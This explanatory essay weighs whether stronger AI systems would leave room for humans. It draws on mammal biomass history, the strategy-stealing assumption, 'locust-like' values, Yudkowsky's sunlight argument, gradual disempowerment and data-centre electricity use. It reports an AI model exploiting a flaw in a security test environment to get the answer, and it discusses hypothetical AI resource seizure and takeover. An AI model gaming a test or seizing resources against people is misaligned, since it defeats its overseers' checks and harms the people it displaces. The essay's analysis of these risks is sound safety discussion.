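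The nearest resources in space are also concentrated in one place. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is only 8 light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 42 years to reach it. In that time, an economy that started with humanity's present energy use of about 20 terawatts and doubled every year would grow to need roughly a third of the Sun's output, so it would not leave the resources near Earth alone just because the rest of the galaxy is empty.

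All of this assumes that the stronger agent wants to keep growing. Humans show that success doesn't always lead to faster growth. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and now grows at less than half that rate, mainly because people choose to have smaller families. But a population that grows slowly can still take up more room if each member uses more.

### Humans as the stronger competitor

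Other mammals have already lived through the expansion of a stronger competitor, humans. Ecologists measure the result by comparing biomass, the total weight of the animals in a group. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study from the Weizmann Institute, wild mammals in the 1850s weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together.

| Biomass, in millions of tonnes | 1850s | Now |
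|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 200 | 60 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Humans and their animals gained about 900 million tonnes of biomass, far more than the 140 million tonnes that wild mammals lost, so the contest was not constant-sum. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that people brought in energy that wild animals could not use. They burned fossil fuels, made synthetic fertiliser, bred more productive crops and cleared land to keep livestock at high densities. Although the total grew, wild mammals ended up with less than a third of the biomass they once had. Growth in the total protects weaker agents only if they can get some of it, or at least keep what they already have.

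The decline began long before 1850. Our World in Data estimates that the biomass of wild land mammals fell from 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Today it is about 22 million tonnes.

Humans have also spread more widely than their competitors. Milo (2025) multiplies the weight of animals by the distance they travel, and estimates that human movement is now about 40 times that of wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (such as insects) combined. By this measure, human movement has increased about fortyfold since 1850, while industrial fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals. The open ocean was a refuge for whales until people had the ships and weapons to hunt them there in large numbers.

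The mammals that gained most are the ones people own. Domesticated mammals together weigh about five times as much as in 1850 and make up 59 per cent of all mammal biomass, compared with 36 per cent for humans and 5 per cent for wild mammals. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Cattle are a very successful species by weight, but their owners dominate them, deciding what they eat, when they breed and when they die. Biomass also doesn't measure whether the animals live well.

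Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) reports that ten of roughly 6,500 species account for about 40 per cent of wild land mammal biomass. White-tailed deer come first, with 45 million animals and 12 per cent of the total, followed by wild boar. People hunted many of the largest species heavily and do not tolerate wolves or lions near their farms, whereas foxes, rabbits and rats can live in fields and cities. Deer in Europe and North America increased partly because people had removed wolves and lynxes. Wild boar also benefited from the loss of predators, according to Scientific American. A weak species can therefore gain from the arrival of a very strong one if the newcomer harms the weak species' enemies more than the weak species itself.

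Other species persist where people have decided to leave them room. In the Caatinga, a large dry forest region of Brazil, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites with those the habitat could once have supported. The combined weight of one animal of each species at each site fell from an average of 390 kilograms to 90, mainly because the large species had gone. Thirty-seven of the 51 species had lost more than half the area where they could once have lived. The sites with the richest wildlife were in protected areas.

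These estimates are uncertain, especially for the distant past. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many people have ignored how little we know about animal numbers before humans spread. Even the current figures rest on population reports for only 392 species, about 6 per cent of those in the analysis, and a model for the others. Critics led by Luca Santini instead used local population densities and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method gives unreasonably high population sizes. But even 55 million tonnes would be only about a twentieth of the weight of humans and their livestock.

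Whales and other marine mammals are the most informative case for a weaker party that hopes for mercy. Their biomass has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species have died out. Their numbers have recovered somewhat in recent decades, after most countries stopped commercial whaling. Many people cared about whales, but their concern became law only after hunters had killed most of the whales.

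### Keeping pace by copying the winner

In the race for the frontier of 1,000 units, the slower agent ended with a tenth because it grew by 2 per cent a year and its rival by 3. If it had copied whatever made its rival grow faster, each would have ended with half. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to AI systems whose goals people do not share. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. Influence here means the flexible kind, such as money or computing power, which people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

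If humans controlled 99 per cent of resources and an AI controlled 1 per cent, humans could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group did what the AI did, they could expect to keep 99 per cent between them. The assumption depends on humans first having AI systems that are just as capable and work reliably on their behalf. It is also less reassuring if humans hold the 1 per cent, because an agent with 99 per cent has options that nobody with 1 per cent can copy, such as overpowering everyone else at once.

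Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the Alignment Forum, objected in the comments that people may be unable to understand an AI's subtler strategies, let alone copy them. An AI assistant that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that answers to nobody. Christiano replied that users wouldn't need to choose the strategy. They could tell their AI to acquire resources and keep them in control, and the AI would understand which resources were worth having. That answers the objection only if people can tell whether they are still in control. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with different goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

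In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith described other ways the assumption could fail. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive, but says human values need not disappear as a result. A security guard who protects your children serves your values, and AI systems could do the same. He asks whether people whose AI systems worked faithfully for them could still lose to people or machines with other aims.

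Carlsmith separates two problems that writers often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, in which everyone would prefer to go slower. For example, competitors might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one sooner, although they would all be better off if they agreed to stop. Such an agreement may be hard to reach. The second, harder problem is an agent that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like". An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would at least hesitate to burn a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster, because it could make paperclips from the galaxy's matter. A locust-like agent has no other use for the galaxy and nothing to gain from an agreement to slow down.

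A 1 per cent advantage in speed could matter a great deal. A ship travelling at half the speed of light takes 20,000 years to cover 10,000 light-years, and one that is 1 per cent faster arrives almost 200 years earlier. If the first to arrive can hold the ground, the faster agent could claim nearly all the distant frontier.

Locust-like agents are an extreme case, but ordinary scruples can also be a handicap. A group that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies, and one that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness its rivals don't. A group that stops to think about what is right may reach open ground late. Unlike the fugitive species in the patch model, humans might be both weaker and slower than their competitors.

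How much the cautious would lose depends on whether attack or defence is easier. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and so expected unchecked locust-like agents to destroy only about 20 per cent of the future's value. This is a guess about weapons and distances nobody has experience of. Easy defence would protect a weaker group's existing holdings, but it would also let the fastest expanders keep everything they reached first.

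Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforces the limits would need enough power to dominate everyone else. He also admits that he chose locusts because nobody can bargain with them, and that real competitors may never develop such values.

### A little sunlight

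Even if AI systems took nearly everything, nearly everything might be enough for them. The solar system is so large that leaving Earth alone would cost almost nothing. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the premise and disputes the conclusion. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts this fraction of the Sun's light:

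(6.4 × 10⁶ / 1.5 × 10¹¹)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for Earth. He compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. Nor could humans count on paying for the light, since comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive.

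The argument holds only if at least one superintelligence wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects one because companies profit from AI that works hard on difficult problems, and will replace any system content with a single solar panel. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which was taking a security test when its target program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, restarted the program with a new instruction and read out the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources after finishing it. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. Even among several superintelligences, one ambitious system could take Earth's sunlight unless the others stopped it.

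Yudkowsky concedes that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. So if an AI cares about humans even slightly, it matters a great deal that leaving the gap would take so little of its income. If it values human survival as much as a billionth of that income, it should leave the gap, because doing so takes less than half that much. It could give up far less if it only wanted to keep people alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 2 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

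Some people think this much concern is likely. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of concern for other people and for animals, and a little of that concern might survive even if training went badly wrong. An AI might also keep Earth's living things out of curiosity. But an AI with a slight interest in humans might not care what they want. A curious AI might keep only a few specimens, and one that liked human conversation might prefer to simulate it.

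The argument from the size of the solar system is weakest early on, when humans would most need it to hold. Before an AI had built anything in space, Earth's mines, power stations and factories would be most of what it could reach, and leaving them to humans could slow its expansion considerably. Humans might also interfere with its plans or build a rival. An AI with a slight concern for humans might spare them once it was rich but do them great damage before then, as people did to whales before protecting them.

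### Losing influence without a conquest

Humans could lose their position without anyone seizing anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without human participation. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary to them. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies mostly make what ordinary people want and can afford.

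If AI systems did the work, most people would no longer have wages to spend. Each company would have a reason to hand more decisions to AI, because rivals that did so could act faster and at lower cost. Governments would face similar pressure from other governments. Officials now depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived off AI profits to one that lives off oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

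Culture would also lose a safeguard against harmful ideologies. So far, these have needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it had stopped benefiting any human.

Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits persuading politicians and the public to allow more automation.

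Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have little say in how the economy develops, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first can lead to the second if people lose the means to stop others from outbidding them for what they need to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people would be permanently disempowered only if they also had no realistic way to regain their influence.

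The comparison with oil states supports only part of this. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Citizens who have strong institutions before the money arrives may be able to keep them. But Norway's government needed Norwegians to run its offices, courts and police, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine a government that would not need its citizens for this work.

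*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at important parts of the work, institutions would still need them. The process could also begin well before AI systems act on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI systems. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to do the work.

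Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They argue mostly from incentives and do not establish how fast influence would disappear or whether voters would notice in time. They do show why good behaviour by each AI system would not be enough. Even if every system did what its owner asked, the combined result could be that nobody needed anything from most people.

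### Competition for electricity

Electricity is one resource that people and AI systems already share. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. AI accounted for only part of this, because data centres also handle ordinary computing. The centres' consumption had been growing by about 12 per cent a year, and the agency expected it to more than double by 2030.

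Supply has grown too. World electricity use rose by about 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.3 per cent, which was more than twice what all data centres used. Globally, therefore, data centres have not been taking power from a fixed stock. If both growth rates continued, though, data centres would need all the world's electricity in about 59 years. Nobody expects that to happen, but it shows why today's small share is a poor basis for predicting the distant future.

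The pressure is much greater in some places. In Ireland, data centres used 5 per cent of metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is highest. The price of this guarantee rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that year's total cost of $14.7 billion to existing and expected data centres. Suppliers pass such costs on, so households and other businesses help pay for the data centres' demand, while the owners of existing power stations gain.

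More demand for electricity does not always raise other people's bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. New customers help pay for existing power lines while the grid has spare capacity. Once capacity runs short, new customers bid up the price for everyone until somebody builds more.

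People run the companies behind this demand, and other people can still refuse them. From about 2021, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin because it feared the local grid could not support them.
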